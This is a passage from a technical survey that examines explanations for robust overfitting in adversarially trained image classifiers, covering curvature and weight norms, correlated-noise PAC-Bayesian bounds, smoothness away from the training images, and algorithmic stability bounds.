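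Of the index's two parts, norms had more influence early in training, and the trace of the Hessian had more after epoch 100, when robust overfitting began. On its face, this favours curvature over norms as the explanation for robust overfitting.

However, some of the rise in curvature may come from shrinking weights. Xu and Zhang later rewrote the paper under the title *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* and reported that the largest Hessian eigenvalues grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150. By the earlier calculation for normalized layers, the tenfold drop in the learning rate at epoch 100 lowers the balanced weight norm by 44% if the gradients stay the same. The smaller norm multiplies the curvature by √10, or about 3.2, without changing any of the network's decisions, so norms and curvature need to be measured together, as in the index.

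The later version gives another reason for the timing. With momentum κ and learning rate η, gradient descent is stable only where the eigenvalues stay below 2(1 + κ)/η. At a momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 for a learning rate of 0.01. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets training settle in sharper regions than before.

Curvature also increased with the perturbation radius. Between 2/255 and 12/255, larger radii led to larger eigenvalues and worse robust test error. Runs with batches of 64, 128 and 256 images had similar curvature, but robust test performance deteriorated more with larger batches. Xu and Zhang attribute this to larger batches having less gradient noise.

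They also conclude that the squared weight norm in their newer bound has a negligible influence on robust overfitting, but they base this on only the 20 directions of greatest curvature, out of millions. With their constants, the full term would be about 3,700 for a network with a weight norm of 28.4, like the ResNet18 trained with fixed weight decay in the previous section. A term this large makes the bound uninformative, but it also means that we can't conclude from the 20 directions that norms are unimportant to the bound.

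### Correlations between weights

Most PAC-Bayesian bounds assume that the noise in one weight is independent of the noise in another. Jin and colleagues drop this assumption and extend the 2023 bound of Xiao and colleagues. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the complexity for a Euclidean attack becomes

$$\frac{B+\varepsilon}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}}\;\sum_l\Big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\Big),$$

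plus a contribution that grows as the noise becomes more correlated. The matrices $R_l^c$ and $R_l^r$ describe how the noise varies together across the columns and rows of layer l.

The bound still contains the product of spectral norms, so this account adds a factor to the norm explanation without replacing it. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, each square root in the last sum ranges from about 22.6 (when the noise is independent) to 512. Correlations can therefore change this part of the bound by a factor of at most 22.6, whereas the product of norms can vary by many orders of magnitude.

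The training method, S2O, penalizes correlations estimated from the network's activations, using only the last layer to save time. Jin and colleagues varied the penalty's strength for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength | PGD accuracy, training | PGD accuracy, test | Gap (points) | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
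| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |

At a strength of 0.1, test accuracy rose by 2.34 points and training accuracy fell by only 0.83, so most of the reduction in the gap came from better generalization. The gap was smallest at 0.3, but two thirds of its reduction came from lower training accuracy, and AutoAttack accuracy was lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

The comparison doesn't include weight norms, so smaller norms could have contributed to the improvement. The gap was also below 10 points without the penalty, which suggests that the networks had not overfit as severely as those in the experiments of Stutz and colleagues.

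### Smoothness away from the training images

A network's loss can be smooth around the training images and steep around other images. The robust generalization gap is at most the standard gap plus the damage an attack does on new images, and that damage made up more than half of the gap for the adversarially trained VGG-19. The damage is at most ε times the steepest slope of the loss within the attack radius of an image, averaged over the whole distribution, so smoothness around the training images alone does not limit it.

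The memorising classifier of Li and Li, which is robust only around the training images, is an extreme case. Its output is constant around each one, so measuring smoothness there would not reveal its large gap. This could help explain why Kim and colleagues found larger gaps in networks with smaller input gradients at the training images.

Li and Li also proved that adversarial training can lead to this kind of memorisation. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches, only one of which carries a meaningful signal. Training passes through three stages and ends with a network that withstands attacks on the training images but not on new ones. As training proceeds in this setting, the network becomes smoother around the training images than over the whole distribution.

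Smoothness over the whole distribution can capture this difference, unlike a product of norms, which is the same for all images. But it tracks the gap partly by definition, because measuring it requires new images, and the damage an attack does on those images is already a large part of the gap. This account therefore shows where the problem occurs more than why training produces it.

### Algorithmic stability

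Li and Li point out that a randomly initialized network, whose predictions are no better than chance, has no robust generalization gap. The gap must develop during training, and stability bounds describe how that could happen. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the final weights. The network's training loss must then be close to its loss on new data.

Xing and colleagues (2021) and Xiao and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to adversarial training. This is difficult because the worst-case loss isn't smooth. A small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to the opposite side of the perturbation ball, which makes the gradient jump.

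The earlier regression example, with input 1, target 1 and a single weight w, shows the effect. Suppose two training runs on slightly different data have reached w = 0.999 and w = 1.001, and both take a step of size 0.1 on this example. Without an attack, the step reduces the difference between the weights from 0.002 to 0.0016. With an attack of radius 0.1, the adversary lowers the input in the first run, where the prediction is too small, and raises it in the second, where the prediction is too large. The weights move to about 1.017 and 0.979, and the difference between them grows to 0.038, 19 times what it was before the step.

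For convex losses, Hosseini and colleagues show that each step adds at most $2\mu L_{wx}\varepsilon$ of extra separation, where μ is the learning rate and $L_{wx}$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the input. These amounts can add up over the run, so their bound grows with the radius and the training time. Longer training still improves the fit, so the sum of the two errors is smallest at an intermediate time. In their formula, when the radius term dominates, quadrupling the radius halves the best total learning rate.

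The prediction that longer training hurts agrees with robust overfitting in general, but its timing is wrong for the usual learning-rate schedule. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over training. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the last 100 epochs add only 5.5% to the sum from the first 100, yet most of the robust overfitting happened during those last epochs. Because the sum only grows, the bound also can't explain the second fall in test error that Dong and colleagues observed after about 1,000 epochs. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which gives an upper limit and doesn't cover the non-convex losses of deep networks.

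The radius term also doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Only the rest of the bound, which remains even without an attack, gets smaller. In practice, however, extra images usually narrow the robust gap.

Stability could include the norm explanation as one factor, because the constants in the bound depend on the weights. For logistic regression, the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input at a rate of at most

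$$1+\frac{\|w\|\,\|x\|}{4}.$$

Larger weights can make each training step more sensitive to the attack. In a deep network, the limits on this sensitivity involve products of layer norms, but the learning rate, the length of training and the attack radius affect stability even when those norms stay fixed.
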